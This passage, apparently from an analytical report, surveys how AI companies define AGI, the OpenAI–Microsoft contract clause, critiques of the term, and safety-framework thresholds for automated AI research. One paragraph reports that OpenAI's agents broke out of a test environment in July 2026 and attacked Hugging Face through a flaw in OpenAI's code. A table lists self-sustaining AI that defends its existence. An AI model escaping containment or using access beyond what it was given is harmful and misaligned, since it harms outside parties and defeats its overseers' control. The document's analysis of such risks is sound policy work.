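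| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Apply before a declaration | Not mentioned |

Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, but acknowledged that this was his own reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported as fact that the clause had been removed. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian news report, added that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI had no obligation to announce AGI, but quoted neither company on these points.

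The inference is sound for most of the financial terms, because OpenAI's payments now have an end date and Microsoft no longer has any exclusivity that AGI could end. It is weaker for the research methods, because the October rule could still apply to them, and a panel might then still have something to decide until 2030. But the amendment may just as well have removed that rule without the announcement mentioning it. Neither company seems to have publicly confirmed what happened to the panel.

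By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that Astra might be AGI, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether that was true.

Musk's lawsuits did not resolve the definition either. In a 2024 suit, he argued that GPT-4 already met the threshold for AGI, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. A ruling on that claim could have given the contract's wording a legal interpretation. In a later case, the jury found in May 2026 that he had waited too long to bring his claims, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reported, so the verdict did not depend on whether any model was AGI.

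### Why both companies preferred dates

A date is even easier to verify than a profit, though it doesn't measure what AI can do. Neither company can dispute whether 2030 has ended or bring the date forward by making an announcement.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud prompted the April talks, because Microsoft feared the plan might breach their contract. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* reports that both sides wanted clearer financial terms and that observers widely considered the new deal helpful for a share sale. Under the October terms, an investor valuing OpenAI had to guess when a panel would verify AGI, because a fifth of the company's revenue depended on it. Under the new terms, the investor mainly has to forecast revenue up to 2030, although the undisclosed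 cap leaves some uncertainty.

OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI, but it gained a cap on the total and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off its income from OpenAI.

The dates do not replace the protection the original clause was meant to provide. In 2019 OpenAI's board could, at least on paper, withhold AGI from a commercial partner if it thought the mission required this. Since October 2025 Microsoft has had rights to models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies have not published. Someone who valued the clause as a safeguard could reasonably see this as a serious loss. However, a board that invoked the old clause would probably have faced a long court case against its largest investor over the meaning of "most economically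 valuable work".

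## How the main AI companies use the term

Outside contracts, AI companies define AGI mostly in essays, interviews and podcasts, where they don't have to keep to one wording. The definitions vary between companies, and sometimes between colleagues or from one year to the next.

### OpenAI's five levels

By 2023 OpenAI's leaders were using looser definitions than the one in the company's charter. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, described AGI as a system that can generalise and take over human work in many areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*. "Many areas" is less demanding than the charter's "most economically valuable work". Altman was glad that the threshold for AGI kept changing, because it made his researchers work harder, but he expected that people would need to agree on a definition within a decade.

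On 9 July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale for tracking progress. Bloomberg obtained it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) and PYMNTS give the details.

- Level 1, chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation.
- Level 2, reasoners: AI that solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
- Level 3, agents: AI that can spend several days acting for a user.
- Level 4, innovators: AI that can help to invent things.
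- Level 5, organisations: AI that can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at Level 1 and close to Level 2. The leaders could change the levels after feedback from employees, investors and the board, according to Quartz.

OpenAI's scale is much less precise than its numbering suggests. Only Level 2 compares a system with a specific group of people. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, adds that this comparison concerned "basic" problems and a person working without tools. No level has a required success rate. The order of the levels is also doubtful, since a system could help chemists invent a new material without being able to run errands for several days.

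Goldman noticed that AGI doesn't appear on the scale, although OpenAI designed the scale to measure progress towards it. AGI could be Level 4, Level 5 or beyond. The forum post *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* objects that the upper levels describe superintelligence, not human-level AI. One could reply that many copies of a human-level system might together do the work of an organisation, as people do. But OpenAI's earlier wording supports the objection. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and expected AI to produce as much as one of today's largest corporations, according to the forum post *"Governance of superintelligence" by OpenAI*. That sounds very like Level 5, which would put AGI below it.

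PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported that Altman discussed OpenAI's five levels of AI with Bloomberg in January 2025 and said "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". The levels range from chatbots to systems that can run a company.

### Altman's changing descriptions

Altman preferred the levels because, he said in a November 2024 talk, a yes-or-no question had become "too coarse". A few weeks later he predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* also reports his view that the world would mostly carry on as before and that many of the dangers would come later, on the way to superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the charter, because a machine that outperformed people at most valuable work would surely matter a great deal unless businesses were very slow to use it. Altman seems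 to have had a lower threshold in mind than the charter's.

In January 2025 Sam Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in a Bloomberg interview. The same month he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning towards superintelligence, according to Time. In February his essay *Three Observations* defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This definition replaces "outperform" in OpenAI's charter with "human level" and "most" with "many", and both changes make the threshold easier to reach.

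In August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, CNBC asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the model brought AGI closer. He replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" and gave two reasons (CNBC, 2025). Different people and companies define it differently, and one common definition, AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, is unstable because work keeps changing. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the work it can do, so its definition has the same problem.

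OpenAI called GPT-5 a "significant step" towards AGI (Milmo and Kerr, 2025, *‘It’s missing something’*). Altman told reporters before the launch that the model was "generally intelligent" but still lacked something important, which Windows Central identifies as the ability to learn on its own. OpenAI's charter doesn't require that ability, so a system that outperformed people at most paid work without learning anything after its release would meet the charter's definition but not Altman's.

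By October 2025, Sam Altman was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said he would rather define that than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. But in an early 2026 Forbes profile he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

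### The principles of April 2026

In *Our principles*, which sets out five commitments for OpenAI, Altman (2026) used "AGI" twice, once in stating the company's mission and once in referring to "other AGI efforts". He did not define it. The company's 2018 charter used the term twelve times, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026). Altman also wrote of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, but did not say how this differs from AGI.

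The count shows only a change of emphasis. More importantly, Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the new document omits the charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so to keep the promise OpenAI would have needed to know what counted as success. OpenAI now expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which doesn't require anyone to declare that AGI has arrived.

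Desmarais expands AGI as "artificial general superintelligence" in the same article. The slip is understandable, since OpenAI increasingly uses "superintelligence" where it might once have written "AGI". In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains the term as the point at which AI surpasses humans. Taken literally, this would mean that AI had already surpassed humans when OpenAI first suggested, in September, that its model Astra might be AGI.

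According to europe.pub, OpenAI has also described a future in which AI outperforms "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". This threshold would rise as the AI improved, as it would with the accountant who uses the AI being tested.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has moved to a higher threshold but still has to choose a human comparison, because perplexity compares models with text rather than with people. Somebody would have to decide how far above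 human level a given score is. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and who would check it.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used a stricter definition than Altman's and has changed it less. In interviews since at least January 2025, he has defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He uses the brain as his standard because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

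For Hassabis, those capabilities include scientific invention. He has suggested giving a system only the knowledge available to Einstein in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. A system would fail if it could only prove other people's conjectures, or if it played Go brilliantly but could not invent a game as good. He also described a test for AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025. Testers would try the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then give it to a few hundred of the world's leading experts for a month or two. If none of them found an obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident that it was AGI.

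Almost every human would fail the relativity test. Hassabis can answer that he is comparing the machine with what human brains in general can do, and that Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's. This is consistent, but it means a machine could surpass every living person at ordinary intellectual work and still not be AGI.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human cognition can achieve, including the work of exceptional scientists and composers. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI some years later.

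Minimal AGI is still hard to reach because it allows no serious gaps. A model that wrote excellent legal briefs but couldn't remember last week's meeting wouldn't qualify. Once a system had passed a broad set of tests, Legg would give a team some months to look for ordinary cognitive tasks that it failed. His procedure is close to Hassabis's, but his testers would look for failures that would be surprising in a typical person, whereas Hassabis's experts would compare the system with the best in their fields.

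Their colleagues' views are further apart. Agüera y Arcas, who also works at Google, holds that language models were already AGI in 2023. He told Musser that today's models can use other software where they are weak, so he sees language as a route to ever broader abilities. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, tends to "steer away from AGI conversations", according to a Verge report reposted by Digitpatrox.

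### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered a lot of hype and science-fiction associations. He described powerful AI by listing six properties.

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
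- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
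- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

The list is much more specific than most company definitions. It includes working conditions, and it leaves out physical skill but not physical work, because a system could run a laboratory through machines. Some of its terms are still imprecise. Mathematics, programming and engineering have no Nobel Prize, so the comparison in those fields is presumably with someone of similar standing. "Most relevant fields" raises the usual question of which fields count and for how much.

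The last two properties depend on hardware as much as on the model. A model that outperformed every Nobel laureate wouldn't qualify if a chip shortage limited its developer to running a thousand copies. This makes sense for Amodei's essay, which is about how quickly AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, since a million fast researchers would achieve more than one. But it makes the definition a poor guide to whether a single system is intelligent.

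The definition of "powerful AI" doesn't list lasting memory, so a model that forgot everything between projects might still qualify if it could finish each one. Altman would say such a model lacked something important. "Powerful AI" is stricter than most definitions of AGI on expertise and speed, but probably more lenient on learning.

### Superintelligence at Microsoft and Meta

Mustafa Suleyman was willing to use the term "AGI" in 2024, about a year after proposing his money test for a more modest kind of AI. In a podcast interview with The Verge that December, he described AGI as a general-purpose learning system that performs well in every setting in which people can be trained, including physical labour. In November 2025, he announced a Microsoft team to build "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI that would "work for, in service of, people and humanity", as quoted in Outlook Business'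 *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

This phrase describes whom the AI is for and does little to specify how capable it must be. One of Suleyman's examples was medical superintelligence, which would be far better than doctors at diagnosis but needn't be good at anything else. Under this usage, unlike the usual one, a system could be superintelligent without being general enough to count as AGI.

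Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself. He also said on an earnings call that he didn't expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" any time soon. The qualification mattered because Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

Mark Zuckerberg first emphasized the breadth of AI's abilities and later their level. In January 2024 he committed Meta to "building full general intelligence". He told The Verge at the time that he had no short definition, and that people could argue about whether it meant human level or something higher, but the important thing was its breadth. In July 2025 he published a letter about "personal superintelligence", which would know its users well and help them achieve their goals. He contrasted this with unnamed others who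 wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. That description brings OpenAI's charter to mind, although he didn't mention it.

The commentator Siegler links the change to Meta's troubles with its Llama models, after which Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI work around "Superintelligence Labs" and spent heavily on hiring. Siegler thinks Meta hadn't cared much about AGI before, which is a little unfair given its 2024 commitment, but the timing does suggest that Meta chose the new word partly to mark a fresh start. Like "humanist", "personal" describes who benefits, and neither company has named a test that would show it had built superintelligence.

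### Musk's and Huang's tests

Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has mostly defined AGI by comparing it with individual people. In April 2024 he defined it as AI smarter than the smartest human and said he expected it within about two years. In October 2025 he wrote on X that AGI would be able to do anything a person with a computer can do, but would not be smarter than all people and computers combined. The second definition is easier to check because it specifies that the person has a computer and doesn't require AGI to surpass all people and computers combined. It seems to exclude physical work, except what a computer can control.

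Neither fits Musk's claim, when he sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, that GPT-4 was already AGI. About six weeks later, he told an interviewer that AGI would probably arrive the following year. Lawyers may have drafted the claim about GPT-4, but Musk brought the lawsuit and stood to gain if the court agreed.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the other companies, said at a press conference in March 2024 that when AGI would arrive depended on its definition. If it meant doing well on a set of tests, perhaps 8% better than most people, he expected it within five years. His examples included bar exams, logic tests and medical school entrance exams. This is one of the lowest thresholds any executive has proposed, because it covers only exams and compares AI mostly with people who never studied for them.

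Two years later Huang accepted a different test. On Fridman's podcast in March 2026, Fridman asked when AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied that he thought AGI had already been achieved, and pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last. He said an agent might create an app that became hugely popular for a short time, but he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On Huang's reading, one lucky product would be enough to pass what sounded like a test of running a business. Suleyman's money test has the same weakness if it is run only once.

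### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Chinese developers also name AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that he expected AGI in two, five or ten years, and in any case within his lifetime. He said DeepSeek was pursuing three routes to it: mathematics and code, models that handle more than text, and natural language. He described mathematics and code as a natural testing ground because, as in Go, a program can check the answers.

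Liang talked about how to reach AGI but said very little about how to recognise it. A definition may matter less to a laboratory whose plans wouldn't change when it passed the threshold. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time and no contract like OpenAI's. Liang said the shortage of advanced chips was its problem, and that money never had been.

At Alibaba's cloud computing conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu described AGI as a system with general human cognitive ability. He said that it was certain to arrive and that its purpose was to free people from 80% of their daily work. He regarded AGI as a starting point for Alibaba's final goal, a superintelligence that would surpass people in every respect and improve itself. Wu expected AI to reach superintelligence by first learning from people, then acting on their behalf, and finally learning directly from the physical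 world.

Wu didn't say whether the 80% figure, which looks like a threshold, referred to hours, tasks or jobs. He presented it as an aim, so a system could presumably have the required ability before it reduced anyone's working hours.

### The definitions side by side

| Company | Wording | What is counted | Comparison group | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter (2018) | AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Valuable work | "Humans" | OpenAI's board |
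| OpenAI, Altman (2025) | AGI works at human level in many fields | Increasingly complex problems | Not specified | Nobody named |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | AGI has all human cognitive capabilities | All cognition, including scientific invention | The best human minds | Leading experts looking for flaws |
| Google DeepMind, Legg | Minimal AGI does what people can typically do | Ordinary cognitive tasks | A typical person | A team looking for failures |
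| Anthropic | Powerful AI, a "country of geniuses" | Expertise, independent work, speed and number of copies | Nobel Prize winners | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Service to people, possibly in one field | Not specified | Nobody named |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Help with a user's own goals | Not specified | Nobody named |
| xAI (2025) | AGI does anything a person with a computer can do | Whatever people do with computers | One person with a computer | Nobody named |
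| Nvidia (2024) | AGI does well on a set of tests | Exams | Most people | Whoever sets the tests |
| DeepSeek | AGI, without a definition | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody named |
| Alibaba | AGI has general human cognitive ability | Cognition, with 80% of daily work as the aim | People in general | Nobody named |

Only Hassabis and Legg describe a procedure that could prove them wrong. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC that companies should have to declare how new products measure up to "globally agreed metrics". Most of the definitions in the table have no such metrics.

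### Why the definitions differ

Differences in research aims explain some of what the definitions contain. Hassabis has spent much of his career applying AI to science, and invention is central to his definition. Amodei trained as a biophysicist, and biology comes first in his list of fields. OpenAI sells tools for work and defined AGI in terms of work. But marketing would also produce a match between definition and business, so the match doesn't favor either explanation. Research aims also can't explain the range of views within Google, unless each executive is pursuing a separate aim. That may be partly true of Legg, who was writing about general measures of intelligence before DeepMind existed.

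There is better evidence that the companies are really uncertain about what AGI means. Academics with nothing to sell disagree about it just as much, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found eight notions of generality in the research literature alone. Models have also gained some abilities before others that people once expected to arrive at the same time. Someone who assumed in 2018 that any machine able to write good software would also learn from experience didn't have to decide which of the two AGI required. Altman, who has himself defined AGI in different ways, said at a conference in June 2025 that "the same person often will define it differently" (AI Magazine, 2025).

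Uncertainty only partly explains how companies use the term. An executive who was merely unsure could give two or three definitions and say which ones current systems meet, as Legg comes close to doing. Companies more often switch to a different term or leave the threshold vague.

The evidence of commercial interest in the term is more specific, especially at OpenAI. Altman attached a footnote to "AGI" in his February 2025 essay to say that he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He knew that the word had legal consequences. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If the report is accurate, a contract influenced a decision about research. Nadella's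 remark about AGI "as defined in our contract" and Musk's conflicting claims of 2024 are further evidence of this commercial interest.

It is harder to prove that companies talk about AGI to raise money. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CNBC that AGI was a distraction promoted by people who "need to keep raising astonishing amounts of funding". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also gives a commercial explanation for the talk of AGI, and describes ChatGPT as the marketing that made further breakthroughs seem imminent. A promise of AGI helps to justify large investments, and Wu made his in a speech that also promoted Alibaba's spending on data centres. But Liang used the term when he wasn't raising money, so fundraising can't be the only reason companies adopt it.

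The commercial explanation is also too flexible, because it can make either choice look self-interested afterwards. Talking about AGI attracts investors and recruits, while avoiding the word lowers expectations and calms regulators. Goldman attributes the retreat from the term in 2025 largely to the disappointing launch of GPT-5. The launch may have encouraged other people to drop the word, but it can't have started Altman's retreat, because he had called a yes-or-no question about AGI too coarse nine months earlier and AGI a sloppy term seven months earlier.

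Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman was disowning the term AGI to avoid regulation. His evidence was mainly that Altman had a motive to do so. Since then Altman has asked the UN Security Council for shared standards and proposed limits on superintelligence, which someone trying to avoid all rules would be unlikely to do. Tegmark could reply that a proposal with no first limit or enforcer places little burden on OpenAI.

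OpenAI published its principles, which mention AGI twice, on 26 April 2026 and announced its new Microsoft contract the next day. If the old contract had been its main reason for avoiding the term, OpenAI should have used it more freely once the AGI clause ended. It did so in September, when it launched Astra, but Astra was also its strongest model yet, so either the new contract or the stronger model could explain the change.

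## Proposals to drop the term and the thresholds used in its place

Some researchers think the difficulty of defining AGI is a reason to stop using it as a goal or milestone. The most important safety rules, those in AI companies' safety frameworks and the European Union's AI Act, already use thresholds for narrower abilities or for the computation used in training instead of AGI.

### AGI as a research goal

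Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". Besides the illusion of consensus and the goal lottery, they describe four problems they think the term makes worse.

- **Bad science.** A vague goal makes it hard for an experiment to fail. A team whose model connects objects with their surroundings can call this "imagination" without showing that it resembles the human faculty.
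- **Hidden values.** Every definition of intelligence favours some abilities over others, but a formula such as Legg and Hutter's can make that choice look purely technical.
- **Generality debt.** Developers who promise a system for every purpose can put off deciding what it is for, which also makes it hard to test.
- **Exclusion.** The companies that can afford the computing power have most influence over the goal. The people affected by it, and experts in the fields that AI is supposed to take over, have much less.

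Their alternative is to pursue many specific goals at once and let more people help to choose them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think better definitions would fix these problems. They think the term "AGI" has gathered so many utopian and dystopian associations that careful definitions can't control how people use it. Recent history supports them, because after Morris and colleagues published their levels in 2023, company leaders went on using "AGI" as loosely as before. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do credit Morris and colleagues with bringing the disagreements about AGI into the open.

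A better defence of the term is that a shared long-term aim can be useful even if it is vague. "Curing cancer" covers many different diseases, yet the phrase helps raise money and bring biologists, chemists and doctors together. Nobody uses it to decide whether a particular drug works. "AGI" could have a similar role, as it did when Goertzel and Pennachin used it to collect very different approaches to broadly capable AI in one book.

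If the field wants a unifying aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is at least as vague as AGI, although they point out that established ways exist to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular users. If a vague aim is acceptable here, AGI should be acceptable as an aim too, provided that nobody uses it as a test, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they wrote it into a contract.

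### AGI as a milestone

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil article by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of capability brings sudden effects. Businesses first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law, which they expect to take decades. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

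Their objection also applies to the charter's definition. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on patients. They conclude that this definition describes the state of the world and cannot be tested on a system in a laboratory.

AI may be adopted faster than electricity was. Sarma and colleagues accept that electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing, but note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and that capable AI might help with its own adoption. The ChatGPT figure is only modest evidence, since trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory.

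A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can do harm before many people have adopted it. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves its tasks, from power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. They argue that because people design those surroundings, they can withhold power however capable the system becomes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the model had exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own code. The agents used their capability to gain power that nobody had meant to give them, so capability and power are less separate than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. They could reply that a better test environment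 would have contained the agents, but such environments become harder to build as models get better at finding flaws.

A threshold can also be useful when nothing changes suddenly at that point. People mature gradually, but a voting age of 18 gives officials one rule to apply. AGI can't currently provide such a rule because people use different tests for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one possible source of sudden effects, which is AI that improves itself recursively, with each system building a better successor. They doubt that this would speed up progress without limit, but they want early warning systems in case they are wrong. Definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, since a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself in this way, or the reverse.

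### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think of it as general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to grasp.

He supports this with a counting argument. In a simplified version, a grid of 10 by 10 black or white squares can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰. A rule for sorting these pictures into two groups assigns each picture to one of the groups, so there are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ possible rules. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. At most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains are then possible, enough to cover only a vanishingly small fraction of the rules.

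Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. This seems right. Nearly all of those sorting rules are random lists, and no computer of limited size could store most of them either. People can learn chess, calculus and programming, although evolution didn't prepare them for any of these, and that is general enough for most purposes.

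LeCun's objection is more useful as a warning about tests. A list of abilities taken from human psychology covers what people are good at, so a machine could do well on it and still be narrow in ways that people don't notice. This is a reason not to treat "human-level" and "general" as the same thing, but it doesn't rule out using human level as a threshold.

### Abilities that can arrive before AGI

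Hendrycks and colleagues, who support defining AGI, also list six other types of AI that matter for strategy. They write that some of these could arrive before or after AGI, but do not order them. The last column below is an inference from their definitions.

| Type | What it can do | Likely order |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Could come before AGI, since many human abilities are irrelevant to it |
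| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | Could come before AGI, for the same reason |
| Self-sustaining AI | Run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | Either |
| Recursive AI | Do all AI research and development without people, producing markedly better AI | Either |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains | After AGI |
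| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | Probably after AGI, since it also needs capable robots |

Recursive AI could arrive before AGI. A system that couldn't follow a melody or judge the tone of a voice would lose points under the 2025 definition of AGI, but it could still design and train a better model. It might then build a successor that qualified as AGI, but the earlier arrival of recursive AI would have been the more important event.

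The economically decisive threshold could come much later than AGI. A system with all the mental abilities of a well-educated adult would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but it could be too expensive to replace many workers, and it couldn't do physical jobs such as bricklaying. A government that waited for AGI before preparing for pandemics and unemployment could act too late on pandemics and early on unemployment.

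Sarma and colleagues also think dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however it is defined. They cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. To avoid this problem, they propose observable triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

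### Company thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each adopted a safety framework that links specific dangerous abilities to precautions. All three cover the automation of AI research, the ability closest to "recursive AI".

| Company | Threshold | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
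| OpenAI (2025) | Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Automated R&D | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
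| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Each framework includes a threshold based on the work of AI researchers and another based on the speed of progress. The first resembles the employment test applied to one profession. A company can use it to assess what a model could do, but has to make a judgement about work that no benchmark fully covers. The second can be assessed from observed results, but those are available only after progress has sped up.

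Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its measure of speed most fully. It defines "double the rate of progress" as two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which together give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two normal years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so Anthropic would have to observe or expect roughly that gain in one year for the rate to count as doubled. It compares the new rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

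This is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improved ninefold in a year while computing power still grew threefold. The combined gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half years' normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' normal algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April because readers could have taken the earlier version to mean researchers' productivity.

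The other threshold allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces. If a model crosses either threshold, Anthropic plans stronger protection against theft, complete logs of its critical development work, and systematic checks for dangerous behaviour. It would also publish a report on the risks, reviewed by at least one independent expert. It promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has a significant lead over competitors, because it thinks that pausing alone could leave less careful developers ahead.

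OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires different precautions at its two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. If a model reached the Critical level in self-improvement, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on which safeguards are needed.

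The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late. If progress ran at five times its old speed for seven months before OpenAI acted, the company would have made as much progress as it previously would have in 35 months. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only category in its GPT-5.5 safety report without outside evaluators. These are strong criticisms of the speed measure, but OpenAI could act sooner if it recognised a superhuman AI researcher first.

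The post proposes that developers stop when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. This threshold would be clearer, but nobody can measure it yet. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and METR considers its current measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Google DeepMind tests models regularly and sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to leave time for a response. When a model reaches a critical level for AI research, the company tightens security around it and requires a written argument that the risk is acceptable before release or large-scale internal use. Covering internal use matters because a model could automate AI research without becoming a product.

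These thresholds are easier to apply than AGI, but they still require judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that this had become increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". The July policy has no separate threshold for entry-level research, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add a threshold that is earlier or easier to measure.

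### OpenAI's automated intern and researcher

OpenAI has also set public goals for automating research. It planned an "automated research intern" for September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded by its own measurements. The intern can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. The next goal, planned for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can carry out larger projects on its own.

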